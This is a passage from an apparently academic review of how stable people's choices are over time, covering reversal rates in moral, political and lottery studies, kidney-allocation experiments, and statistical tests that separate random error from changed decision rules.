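Hedging is a less likely explanation when nothing depends on the answer and a week passes between repeats. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas about whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", with "neither" in the middle, and received a flat fee of one dollar per session. Six to eight days later they judged the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

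On average, 14% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other, and the figure ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. These changes were substantial, at about three and a half points. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. If the scale had had no midpoint and those people had picked a side at random, the average reversal rate would have been around 20%. In total, 54% of participants reversed at least one of their six judgments, so the reversals did not come from a few erratic people.

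To test whether people had changed their minds for a reason, such as further thought or a conversation, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought back 241 of the participants for a third session after another week. If a change of mind between the first two sessions lasted, the second and third answers should be the same. If each answer is an independent draw, half of the people who reversed once should reverse again, because the third answer is equally likely to match the first or the second. The odds of reversing a judgment at the third session were about five times as high for people who had already reversed it as for those who had not. This suggests that many of the first reversals did not last.

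Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and these people made less than a fifth of the reversals. However, participants may not have taken imaginary sacrifices very seriously, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that judgments about real cases could be more stable.

### Political opinions and survey choices

Political scientists have argued about reversals for longer than moral psychologists have. Converse (1964) found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly from one interview to another. He concluded that many respondents had no real opinion on these issues, and he called their answers "nonattitudes". Ghafouri and colleagues note that people may give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

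Jenke and King dispute this explanation in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026). Most of their evidence comes from conjoint questions, in which respondents choose between two invented candidates or policies described by lists of features, like the pairs of kidney patients. Jenke and King repeated a question within the same online survey, typically after three similar ones. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents reversed their choice. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and also found that much of the variation in answers was random noise.

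Jenke and King obtained a similar figure from one of the oldest surveys of this kind, which asked voters in Elmira, New York, twice in a month about their choice in the 1948 presidential election. Between 11% and 33% changed their answer. The figure is a range because some people dropped out before the second interview.

Jenke and King argue that if people had no opinions, decades of survey research would not have found so many repeatable patterns in their answers. They also tested whether badly written questions caused the reversals. Improving the wording of four questions from a national election survey did not significantly change the reversal rate for any of them. They conclude that much of the instability is intrinsic to human thinking.

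In another experiment, Jenke and King told respondents that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote for four offices. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of a good result for each office, but 45% of respondents split their votes. The average across eight versions of the experiment was about half. Jenke and King point to probability matching, the habit of choosing an option about as often as one expects it to be the better one. But people may also have split their votes deliberately, as the students did with lotteries. The experiment therefore shows that answers vary even when people know the odds, but not whether they intend the variation.

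### The rates compared

The table gives the reversal rate between two answers in each study. The rates for the three-answer experiments use the two-thirds conversion.

| Time between answers | Choice | Participants and incentive | Reversal rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, other questions between | Lotteries, hard questions | 80 students, one round paid | 30% | Agranov and Ortoleva |
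| Same session, other questions between | Lotteries, one clearly better | The same 80 students | 1% | Agranov and Ortoleva |
| Same session, in a row | Lotteries, hard questions | The same 80 students | 27% | Agranov and Ortoleva |
| Same session, in a row | One hard lottery question, high stakes | 26 students, one answer paid | 33% | Agranov and Ortoleva |
| Same session, in a row | Money sooner or later | 47 students, 6 of them paid | 23% | Agranov and Ortoleva |
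| Same session, in a row | Sharing money | 57 students, 12 of them paid | 28% | Agranov and Ortoleva |
| Same session, other questions between | Mostly candidates and policies | 53 online surveys, imaginary choices | 23% | Jenke and King |
| 6–8 days | Moral dilemmas | 288 adults, flat fee | 14% | Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong |
| 6–8 days, second to third session | Moral dilemmas | 241 of the same adults, flat fee plus a bonus for finishing | 12% | Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong |
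| One month | Presidential vote | 1948 voter panel | 11–33% | Jenke and King |

These figures can't be used to rank the domains, because each depends on which questions the researchers chose. In the lottery experiment, the same students reversed 30% or 1% of their choices, depending on the question. Boerstler and colleagues found a similar gap in choices between kidney patients, which changed often for controversial pairs and hardly ever for uncontroversial ones.

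An overall reversal rate can also hide that one answer is less stable than the other. *Measuring and modeling the (limited) consistency of free choice attitude questions*, by Laurent, Rungie and colleagues, studied surveys in which people say whether a statement applies to a brand. On average, those who said yes were no more likely to say yes than no when asked again. Suppose that 20% of people say yes in each survey, and half of those who say yes in the first switch to no in the second. To keep the total at 20%, another 10% of the sample must switch from no to yes, so the overall reversal rate is 20%. But seven in eight of those who first said no repeat their answer, compared with half of those who first said yes.

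### What makes reversals more likely

Most of the evidence suggests that people reverse choices mainly when the options are close, but options can have similar average payouts without being hard to choose between. One of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions offered either 17 tokens for certain or an even chance of 17 or 18. The average payouts differ by only half a token, yet just 6% of students changed their answer, because there is no reason to prefer the certain 17. In the hard question with payouts of 38 or 77 against 16 or 94, the averages differ by more than seven tokens, but the option with the higher average is also riskier, and 39% changed their answer.

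Conflict between the options' advantages may therefore matter more than a small difference in overall value. Even after allowing for differences in expected utility, Agranov and Ortoleva found more reversals on hard questions. Their estimates of utility were rough, because they inferred each student's attitude to risk from a single investment decision. But if they are right, a Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference in scores, will predict too many reversals when one option is slightly better in every respect and too few when each option has a large advantage over the other. Preference noise would produce this pattern, since a shift in the weights can change the choice only if the options have competing advantages.

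People also change their answers more often when a question is complicated or unfamiliar. Jenke and King compared 11 survey questions and found that answers were less stable on the questions people took longer to answer. Hardly anyone changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question about whether environmental regulation should be tougher or was already a burden on business. That question had a seven-point scale, and a move of one point counted as a change. By the same standard, 49% of the answers in the moral dilemma study changed, although only 14% crossed the midpoint. Much of the 53% may therefore be small adjustments by people with a fairly steady view.

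People reverse their choices more often when they are rushed. When Jenke and King randomly limited the time for each conjoint question, people with two seconds reversed about half of their choices, roughly the rate expected if they were choosing at random. With six seconds, the rate was 26%. Even without a time limit, it levelled off at 22% among respondents who took about ten seconds or more.

The best evidence on longer gaps between tests comes from studies of risk-taking. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They used test-retest correlations, which measure how well people keep their positions relative to one another. These correlations fell as the gap grew, over periods of up to about 20 years. They fell more steeply for questionnaires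 about attitudes and habits than for tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

The lottery-type tasks were unreliable even before any change over time. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated how much of the variation between people was more than random error: 61% for people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks, 60% for reports of how often they did risky things, such as smoking, and only 25% for choices in tasks. A short series of such choices is therefore a poor guide to how one person differs from another. The low figure does not mean that people reversed most of their choices, because a few slips are enough to scramble the ranking of participants with similar preferences, and a task score may combine many choices.

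The table shows no clear rise in reversals when the gap between answers is a week or a month. But the studies with longer gaps asked different people different questions, so we can infer little from them about the effect of the gap. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give the same questions to similar groups and vary only the time between answers.

### Memory and the cause of a reversal

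People who remember their first answer may repeat it to appear consistent, which hides instability. Suppose someone would reverse 30% of their answers if they considered every question afresh, but they remember and repeat a third of their original answers. The measured reversal rate will be only 20%. Memory can also raise the measured rate, as it did when students remembered choosing one lottery and deliberately picked the other.

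Researchers try to keep respondents from recognizing a repeated question by changing names, swapping the options' positions or adding other questions in between. This seems to work fairly well for conjoint questions. Jenke and King report that none of the 9,472 respondents in the surveys by Clayton's group mentioned seeing a repeated question. People can notice a repeat without mentioning it, but Jenke and King say further tests also found no sign that respondents remembered.

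Waiting longer makes people more likely to forget their first answers, but it also gives them time to learn something new or change their minds. Some participants will also not return, and if they are less consistent than those who stay, the measured reversal rate will be too low. Jenke and King chose to repeat questions within a single session partly because few people leave halfway through and little can change their views in a few minutes. However, such a survey can't measure drift over weeks.

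Different kinds of instability can produce the same reversal rate, even if the rate is measured perfectly. As in the earlier ceiling calculation, a rate of 20% can come from occasional slips on every question or from choosing at random on some of them. It could also come from a fifth of people changing their minds for good between the two sessions, and a model that used only the newer answers could then predict every later answer correctly. Two answers per question are not enough to distinguish these cases. A longer record of repeated answers to one question can show whether that answer is stable, but not which rule produced it.

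## Multi-session experiments: models of individual people choosing kidney recipients

Researchers can test whether a person's decision rule has changed by fitting a separate choice model to each session and comparing the models' predictions. Two studies did this for individual people choosing which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Both studies also repeated a few pairs of patients in every session, so they measured the stability of people's answers as well as of their fitted models.

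### The designs

Boerstler and colleagues ran two experiments with volunteers from Prolific, an online recruitment service. Participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, judging 60 pairs of patients in each session. In Study One, patients differed in decades of life gained, number of child dependents, drinks per day before diagnosis, and past serious crimes. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant, and obesity.

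A computer generated most of the pairs at random, but six pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers chose three that they expected nearly everyone to agree on and three that they expected to be controversial. They disguised the repeats by swapping the patients' positions and shuffling the features. In Study Two, a pop-up window asked participants to confirm each choice. For each repeated pair, they went back to change their choice less than 2% of the time, so mistaken clicks probably explain few of the reversals. The analysis covers people who gave at least 300 answers, who were 19 of the 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of the 82 in Study Two.

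Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with 404 people, each of whom completed three to five sessions of 60 pairs, about two days apart. They described each patient by eight features: those from the earlier experiments plus the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. Again, six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of these pairs, one patient was better on one feature and the other patient was better on the remaining seven. In two more, each patient had two advantages and the remaining features were equal. In the last two, each patient had four advantages. In one of these pairs, Patient B had four dependents to Patient A's two, had more years of life to gain, drank less and had a slightly lower risk of rejection. But Patient A had waited longer, would work more hours, had a healthier weight and had no convictions, while Patient B had two.

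### How often people changed their answers

Both studies define response stability in the same way:

response stability = (times the person chose their more frequent answer) / (times the pair appeared)

Someone who chose the same patient in eight of ten presentations has a response stability of 80%.

In Study Two, average stability was at least 99% for each of the three uncontroversial pairs, but 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% for the controversial ones. Individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any repeated pair. In Study One, where patients had fewer features, stability was between 90% and 95% for the pairs meant to be controversial. Only one of those pairs really divided the participants.

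Keswani and colleagues found that average instability (one minus response stability) ranged from 6% to 20%. People were most stable on pairs in which nearly all features favoured the same patient.

These percentages are lower than the rates at which two answers from the same person would differ. A person who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers to two presentations of the same pair 32% of the time. For the controversial pairs in Study Two, the averages and the spread between people imply that two answers from the same person differed about one time in five. That rate is between those for the moral dilemmas (14%) and the hard lottery questions (30%) in the test-retest experiments.

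Response stability is also inflated for people who saw a pair only a few times. The coin-tosser described earlier, who appears to have a usual answer 62% of the time over ten presentations, would score 66% over six and 59% over twenty. In the larger study, people who completed three sessions saw each pair six times, and those who completed five saw it ten times, so a coin-tosser would look more stable after three sessions than after five.

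The bias is small for people with firm views. Over six presentations, someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time scores 80.6% on average, while someone who gives it 60% of the time scores about 67%. The measure mainly makes it hard to distinguish having no preference from having a weak one. Comparing every answer with every other answer to the same pair avoids this problem, because the answers of someone who chooses at random match half the time on average, regardless of how many answers they give.

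#### Haste, complexity and close calls

Boerstler and colleagues tested three explanations for the reversals. The first was that people answered too quickly. But when the researchers kept only the answers that took at least nine seconds, average stability in Study Two was 92%, about the same as the 93% for all answers. People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair that opened this report, they took 13.7 seconds on average for an unusual answer and 9.1 seconds for a usual one. This is compatible with Jenke and King's finding that people given only two seconds chose almost at random, because the participants here set their own pace and probably spent longer on the pairs they found hard.

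Difficulty comparing many features at once does not seem to explain the instability either. In one uncontroversial pair, the patients differed on all five features, and stability was still 99%.

The third explanation, that people waver when the two patients have similar scores, had the most support. Boerstler's group fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial pairs, the correlation between this gap and response stability was 0.43.

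Part of that correlation may be circular, because the fit included the answers to the repeated pairs, and contradictory answers make a pair look like a close call whatever the reason for the contradiction. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the weights only to pairs that weren't repeated, and still found less stable answers on close calls. However, they did not rescale the weights, and an inconsistent person has smaller weights, which make every pair look close. Boerstler's group rescaled each person's weights to the same overall size. Since each study avoids the other's main flaw and both found the same pattern, the link between close calls and unstable answers is probably real.

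Keswani's group also found less stable answers among people whose fitted models spread importance over more features.

### Comparing models from different sessions

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression and a random forest to each participant's answers from each session. Logistic regression is the linear method behind the Bradley-Terry fits described earlier. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and can represent cut-offs and interactions. The team then calculated how often two models from different sessions made the same prediction across every possible pair of patients (5.76 million pairs in Study Two).

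Sixty answers are too few to determine a rule exactly, so even a perfectly consistent person's models would differ somewhat between sessions. To estimate this effect, the researchers invented a participant who always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, breaking ties in favor of the patient with more dependents, and then by life years, obesity and working hours. They applied this rule to the same pairs that real participants had seen and fitted models to the resulting choices. They also compared the models of different people. The average agreement in Study Two was as follows.

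| Models compared | Answers used for each model | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial rule, different sessions | One session | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Same person, different sessions | One session | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Different people | All of that person's sessions | 73.4% | 77.7% |

Study One gave similar results. Boerstler and colleagues took the gap between the first two rows as evidence that people change their decision-making models between sessions.

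#### A baseline without mistakes

The artificial participant never makes a mistake, so it is too strict a baseline. If a real person kept the same rule but made random errors, the models of their different sessions would also be less similar to each other than the artificial participant's, so the comparison cannot distinguish random errors from a change of rule.

We can get a rough idea of the effect of errors from the averaging method described earlier, which uses the average difference between chosen and rejected patients as the weights. Suppose there are five features, with normally distributed differences that all have a standard deviation of 1, and the person answers 60 questions per session. If random error flips a fraction e of the answers, the fitted weights have an expected length of s = 0.80(1 − 2e) in the true direction. In each of the four other directions they have random scatter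 with a variance of 1/60. The typical angle θ between two sessions' weights is then given by

cos θ = s² / (s² + 4/60)

and the two models disagree on a share of questions equal to θ divided by 180 degrees. With no errors, they agree on 86% of questions, close to the agreement for the artificial rule. With 10% of answers flipped, they agree on 83%, and with 20% flipped, on 78%.

By this estimate, random error would have to flip about a fifth of the answers to produce the whole gap of 7 to 9 points between real participants and the artificial one. But participants departed from their usual answer in 7% of presentations of the repeated pairs, and 13% of the controversial ones. Noise of that size would explain only part of the gap.

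The rest may not come from people changing their rules, because real people's rules may be harder to learn from 60 answers than the artificial one. If someone uses a cut-off, such as whether a patient has any dependents, the weight a linear model gives to dependents will depend on which pairs the session included, so the fitted weights can change between sessions even if the person's rule stays the same.

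The models may also have learned to favor the left or right side of the screen by accident. Boerstler's group gave the models each patient's features separately, as well as the differences between the two patients, so a model could choose a different patient when the two swapped places. Cousins and colleagues rule this out in their own models with an axiom. With only 60 answers per session, accidental side preferences could add to the disagreement between session models. A fairer baseline would simulate each participant with their own fitted rule and error rate.

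#### Agreement with oneself and with others

The last row of the table, which compares models of different people, is not directly comparable with the others either. Each of its models used 300 to 600 answers, up to ten times as many as a session model, and so had much less random scatter. This may partly explain a result that Boerstler and colleagues found surprising, that models of the same person from different sessions agreed only about six points more than models of different people.

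The effect is visible in the extreme cases. The random forests of the two most similar participants in Study Two agreed on 96.1% of pairs. The most stable participant's session models agreed on only 89.6%, and the artificial rule's session models never agreed on more than 90.6%. A fixed rule doesn't change between sessions, so the amount of data must account for much of this difference. If the researchers had also used one session per model to compare people, those models would have agreed less, and the gap would have been wider than six points.

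#### Agreement corrected for chance

Keswani and colleagues measured model stability on a scale that corrects for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two models would match if each chose at random while keeping its own overall rate of choosing the first patient. If each model chooses the first patient half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and two models that agree on 80% of pairs have a stability of 0.60. With the same 50% chance agreement, the random forests in Study Two would have stabilities of about 0.59 for the same person, 0.77 for the artificial rule and 0.47 for different people.

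Keswani's group fitted a logistic model to each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. They had no simulated participant for comparison, but they examined whether model stability depended on the time between sessions. This is a better test for drift, because random error and small samples should reduce stability equally whether sessions are two or eight days apart, while drift should reduce it more for distant sessions. Model stability fell as the gap grew, but the rank correlation was only −0.12.

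Even that weak trend has other possible explanations. A person's longest gap always includes their first session, so the trend could come from people getting used to the task and then staying the same. The analysis also combined data from everyone, and people who took longer breaks between sessions may have been less consistent to begin with. Comparing gaps only within each person and leaving out the first session would help rule out both explanations.

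### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split their participants into four groups, using the median of average response stability and the median of cumulative model stability, which is the sum of the model stability between consecutive sessions.

| Answers | Session models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features, with growing reliance on the most important one |
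| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More features at first, then the same trend |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Most features, with changing importance |

To describe how many features a person used, the researchers calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for a model's predictions among its features. They then used entropy to measure how evenly the credit was spread. Entropy is zero if one feature has all the credit and about 2.1 if eight features share it equally. It fell over the sessions in both groups with stable answers (correlations of −0.23 and −0.19), but showed no significant trend in the group with unstable answers and stable models.

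The falling entropy is fairly good evidence of change, because a constant level of random error would not produce a trend. The higher entropy of the groups with unstable answers is less informative. When a model learns from only 60 noisy answers, features that don't matter to the person get some weight by chance, so the person appears to use more features than they do.

In the group where both measures were unstable, the researchers reported that feature importance shifted considerably and that this shift correlated with session number at 0.74. But their measure adds up the squared changes from each session to the next, so it can never go down. Even if the fitted weights varied randomly around a fixed average, the total would rise with every session. Measuring the distance from the first session's weights would be more informative, because that distance would stay about the same after the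 second session if the weights varied randomly, but keep growing if they drifted steadily.

After the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings differed most from the fitted models in the two groups with stable answers, because people in those groups rated more features as relevant than the models used. They may have overstated how many features they considered, or the models may have missed features that rarely decided a choice. But the difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it was not significant when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in their own words.

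#### Uncertain boundaries between the groups

Splitting a sample at the median labels about half of it unstable, however stable people are overall. It will also put many people near the median in the wrong group. Someone who completed three sessions answered the repeated pairs 36 times in total. If they gave their usual answer 87% of the time, chance alone would move their score by about six percentage points in either direction. Response stability and model stability were also strongly correlated (0.65), so people who were above the median on one and below it on the other were probably often close to a median. The two smaller groups may therefore differ less from each other than their labels suggest.

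Another problem is that the formula for model stability adds terms up to the fifth session, but most participants completed only three or four. If applied as written, it would give a total of 1.6 to someone with three sessions and a stability of 0.8 between consecutive sessions, and 2.0 to someone with five sessions and a stability of 0.5. The first person would count as less stable despite having more consistent models. Averaging over the available sessions would avoid this.

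### Predicting stable and unstable people

Keswani and colleagues compared three kinds of choice model. Two were neural networks fitted separately to 80% of each participant's answers and tested on the rest. One used the Bradley-Terry formula but calculated each patient's score with a network instead of a weighted sum. The other predicted the choice directly. The third model was GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned it on half of everyone's answers, with the differences between patients written out as text.

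Keswani and colleagues report that the individual Bradley-Terry network's error rate was on average 0.16 higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. The other individual network showed a similar pattern. Both networks' error rates were 0.11 higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for the two groups who were unstable on only one.

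GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Its error rate was only 0.05 higher for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable group, and 0.03 higher for the doubly stable group than for the mixed groups. A pooled model with no information about whose choice it is predicting cannot learn an individual's rule, so it gains little from that person's consistency.

Pooling does not always reduce accuracy so much. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, used data from the same kidney survey as Boerstler's group. With XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, individual models were right 91.9% of the time in the first dataset and 89.9% in the second, compared with 91.5% and 90.9% for pooled models. However, the first dataset included details such as the participant's city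 and time zone, which may have helped a pooled model recognise individuals.

Sheraz and colleagues also gave the pooled models a measure of how stable each participant's answers were. This sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, but always by less than one point. The small effect makes sense, because knowing that someone is inconsistent helps us predict how often a model will be wrong about them, but not which patient they will choose.

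#### How much of the extra error is avoidable?

Unstable answers are harder to predict, so some of the 0.16 difference would remain even with perfect models. Suppose people in the doubly stable group give their usual answer 95% of the time and those in the doubly unstable group give it 80% of the time. These rates are invented but plausible, given the average instability of 6% to 20%. A perfect model would then be wrong 5% of the time for the first group and 20% for the second, a difference of 0.15. In that case, almost all of the 0.16 difference would come from unstable answers, and no better model could remove that part.

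Keswani and colleagues did not subtract a separate ceiling for each group, so their results don't show how much of the difference a better model could recover. This can't be worked out from the repeated pairs alone. The researchers chose those pairs partly because people disagreed about them, and each person's answers tend to be more stable on pairs that people agree about. If randomly generated pairs are easier, their ceilings will be higher and probably closer together than the repeated pairs suggest. But a model fitted to noisy answers also has less accurate weights, so noise can push its error above the minimum set by the ceiling even if the person's rule stays the same.

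Some of the difference also comes from how the researchers formed the groups. A person has low model stability when models fitted to different sessions disagree, which usually means that 60 of their answers predict the next 60 poorly. As expected, a model fitted to that person's answers makes more mistakes.

Repeated questions could also raise the network's test accuracy, mainly for people who keep giving the same answer. They made up 12 of the 60 questions in each session, so a random split will put copies of the same pair in both the fitting and test data unless the researchers remove them. The network can then learn a person's answer to that exact pair.

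### How predictions worsened over time

A random split mostly hides drift, so Keswani and colleagues also fitted the Bradley-Terry network to a single session and measured its error on later sessions, in batches of ten questions. For the doubly unstable group, error rose significantly with the number of questions since training when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session. For the second session, the trend was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

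The size of the increase can be calculated from a regression in the paper's appendix, which predicts error from the logarithm of the number of questions since training. For models from the first session, predicted error in the doubly unstable group rises from about 27% after 10 questions to 31% after 240, equivalent to four more sessions. In the doubly stable group, it rises from 15% to 17%. Both increases are small compared with the 12-point difference between the groups after 10 questions.

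Error also grew for stable people, and for models from the second session it grew faster in the doubly stable group than in the doubly unstable one. The exception for the second session may mean little, because with the other individual network, the estimated error in the doubly unstable group rose with the number of questions for models from all four sessions. The significance levels are probably overstated, because an ordinary regression treats its data points as independent. The regression for the first session used 28,219 data points from at most 404 people.

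A model's error can rise even if people's weights haven't changed. If participants became tired and answered more randomly in later sessions, an old model would make more mistakes, but so would a new one. Comparing an old and a new model on the same session avoids this problem. For the doubly unstable group, the regressions imply that a model from the first session would be wrong on about 31% of the answers in the fifth, compared with 27% for a model from the fourth. For the doubly stable group, the figures are 17% and 14%. The newer model is therefore more accurate by about three percentage points in both groups.

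That would fit a modest drift in people's weights, but there are two other possible explanations. People may have answered more carefully in the fourth session than in the first, which would give the later model better training data. The estimates also come from different groups of people, because only the 132 participants who completed all five sessions could be used to test the fourth-session model.

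Those 132 people were the 11% who completed all five sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. About a third completed three sessions. Dropout may therefore have made people look more consistent than they are. The five sessions took just over eight days on average, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change more over longer periods. The participants were members of the public choosing between imaginary patients, so doctors who make real allocation decisions may be more or less consistent.

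Keswani and colleagues think that an AI system should follow a person's change of view when it is considered, but not when it results from tiredness. Choices alone seldom reveal why someone changed, but the study's published data could help with the narrower task of separating random error from changed preferences. Each repeated pair appeared twice in every session, as a true-and-error analysis requires.

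## Statistical tests that separate random error from a changed decision rule

Random error can reverse a person's answer to a repeated question at any time, but a change of view between two sessions can only cause reversals across those sessions. If people contradict themselves more often across sessions than within a session, random error alone is unlikely to be the reason. Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist at California State University, Fullerton, and his colleagues have built a family of true-and-error models on this comparison. Other methods don't need repeated questions, and most of them use the order of a person's answers instead.

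### Reversals within and between sessions

A true-and-error model assumes that a person has one true preference on each question throughout a session and reports the opposite with probability e, independently each time. Two answers within the session then differ only if exactly one of them is an error. This happens with probability

w = 2e(1 − e).

If the true preference has reversed by the next session, the two answers differ when both are correct or both are errors, with probability 1 − w. So if a share c of true preferences change between sessions, the reversal rate across sessions is

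b = (1 − c)w + c(1 − w), which gives c = (b − w) / (1 − 2w).

Suppose people reverse 18% of repeated questions within a session and 26% across sessions. The within-session rate implies an error rate of 10%, because 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18. The across-session rate then implies that 12.5% of true preferences changed between sessions, because (0.26 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18) = 0.125. This is more than the eight-point gap between the two reversal rates because a person whose preference has changed may repeat their old answer by mistake.

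Averaging reversal rates across different questions can distort the estimate. For example, half the questions might be easy, with no errors or changes, while on the other half people err 20% of the time and change 25% of their preferences. The true share of changes is again 12.5%, but the formula gives only 6.6% when applied to the average rates. Birnbaum's models avoid this by allowing the error rate to differ between questions.

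*Individual true and error model* (2020) describes the usual design. People answer the same or similar questions twice in each block, usually with other questions in between and perhaps with the options in reverse order. If each person completes one block, researchers can estimate how common each true preference is in the group. To study how one person changes, they need several blocks from that person.

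The kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues, which showed participants six pairs of patients twice in every session, meets these requirements. But someone who completed all five sessions provides only 30 within-session comparisons. At a reversal rate of 18%, the standard error is seven percentage points, almost as large as the gap in the example. Averaging over the 132 people who completed every session would reduce the error to about one point. Researchers could therefore use the data to tell whether preferences changed in the group, but seldom whether a particular person's did.

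### Telling a stable rule from repeated mistakes

An answer that looks like a mistake may come from a consistent rule. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) tested this in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models of risky decision*. In two sessions a week apart, 102 students chose between urns of prize tickets. One urn held 90 tickets worth $96, five worth $14 and five worth $12. The other held 85 worth $96, five worth $90 and ten worth $12. The first urn stochastically dominates the second, meaning that its chance of paying at least any given amount is never lower and is sometimes higher.

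Each block of questions contained two pairs of this kind. Birnbaum and Bahra explain the analysis with two invented participants who each complete 20 blocks.

| | Jane | Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with two violations of dominance | 2 | 4 |
| Blocks with one | 9 | 4 |
| Blocks with none | 9 | 12 |
| Share of all answers that violate dominance | 33% | 30% |
| Error rate estimated from blocks with one violation | 34% | 11% |
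| Blocks with two violations expected from error alone | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Jane chooses the worse urn more often than Joe, but her answers are so erratic that error alone could explain all her violations. Joe makes few errors, so his four double violations suggest that he truly preferred the worse urn in about a quarter of the blocks. He may have learned to recognise the better one during the study. A model based only on the total number of violations would not capture this difference.

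Of the 102 real students, 67 chose the worse urn in both pairs more often than the better urn in both. By the model's estimate, these students truly preferred the worse urn in more than half of their blocks. An analyst who assumed that nobody could prefer the worse urn would have counted most of these choices as noise.

The study also compared answers across different questions, which can show what rule a person is using. In one pair, a safe urn held tickets for $2, $30 and $35, and a risky urn held tickets for $2, $5 and $95. In a second pair, a $98 ticket replaced the $2 ticket in both urns. Anyone who ignores the ticket the urns share should answer both pairs the same way. The median student chose the risky urn 24% of the time in the first pair and 94% in the second.

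The priority heuristic predicts the reverse. It says that a person applies a list of tests in order, comparing the worst prizes first and looking at the best prizes only if the earlier tests don't settle the choice. It correctly predicted the majority's choice in only 16 of 51 such pairs. After allowing for error, Birnbaum and Bahra found nobody whose answers satisfied the heuristic.

True-and-error models can fail too, because they imply that people reverse fewer than half of their answers within a block and that reversals in the two directions are equally common. A student who deliberately picked each lottery once, as some did in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, would break the first condition.

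A more common difficulty is that the model counts every fluctuation within a session as error, including preference noise and brief changes of rule. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2023) describes a version in which a person's parameters vary randomly over time, changing their true preferences. If these changes are gradual, answers to the same question should differ more often when they are given further apart in time. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan 2020* tested the standard analysis on simulated data from 57 models, some of which broke its assumptions, and found it robust to certain violations.

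### Changed weights or changed consistency

A person's fitted weights can differ between two sessions because their trade-offs changed or because they answered less consistently. Suppose the invented person's weights of 0.1 per life year and 1.2 per dependent fell to 0.06 and 0.72. A dependent would still be worth 12 life years, so only the consistency of the answers would have changed. If the weights instead became 0.1 and 0.6, the trade-off would have changed, because a dependent would be worth six life years.

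Swait and Louviere proposed a test in 1993 that separates random error from a changed decision rule in choice surveys. The analyst fits three models to the two sets of answers together, each with fewer free parameters than the last. The log-likelihoods below are invented. A log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to all the recorded answers, so values closer to zero mean a better fit.

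| Fit to two sessions with eight features | Free parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for each session | 16 | −70.0 |
| Same weights, all multiplied by one factor in the second session | 9 | −73.0 |
| Same weights in both sessions | 8 | −76.5 |

The first comparison tests whether the trade-offs changed. Twice the difference between the first two log-likelihoods is 6.0. If the trade-offs had stayed the same, this figure would exceed 14.1 in about 5% of large samples, so 6.0 is no evidence of a change. The second comparison tests whether the common factor is needed. Here, twice the difference in log-likelihood is 7.0, above the corresponding threshold of 3.8, so the person's consistency probably changed.

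The common factor has no single psychological meaning, because feeling more strongly about every feature and making smaller errors have exactly the same effect on choices in a Bradley-Terry model. With only 60 answers per session, a real change in trade-offs could easily fail to reach the threshold. The test is more informative for large groups, or for one person with many more answers.

### Hidden states with different rules

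Comparing sessions can miss a change that begins and ends within a single session. Analysts can look for such changes with a hidden Markov model, which uses the order of the answers. They assume that the person is in one of a few states, each with its own decision rule, and that after each answer the person stays in that state or moves to another with a certain probability. Analysts cannot observe the states, so they infer them from the choices.

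*Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes a version used in neuroscience that gives each state its own regression weights. If the regressions are logistic, the model amounts to several Bradley-Terry fits like those in the kidney studies, plus probabilities of moving between them. Researchers have used the method to study courtship in flies and to show that mice rely on different neural circuits in different states. The neural evidence matters because it doesn't come from the choices used to infer the states.

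Suppose the invented person sometimes weighs years against dependents and sometimes looks only at years. They have a 95% chance of keeping the same rule from one question to the next, so each rule lasts for 20 questions on average. They face a series of pairs in which Patient A would gain ten fewer years than Patient B but has two more dependents. They choose B about 20% of the time when they weigh both features and about 73% of the time when they look only at years.

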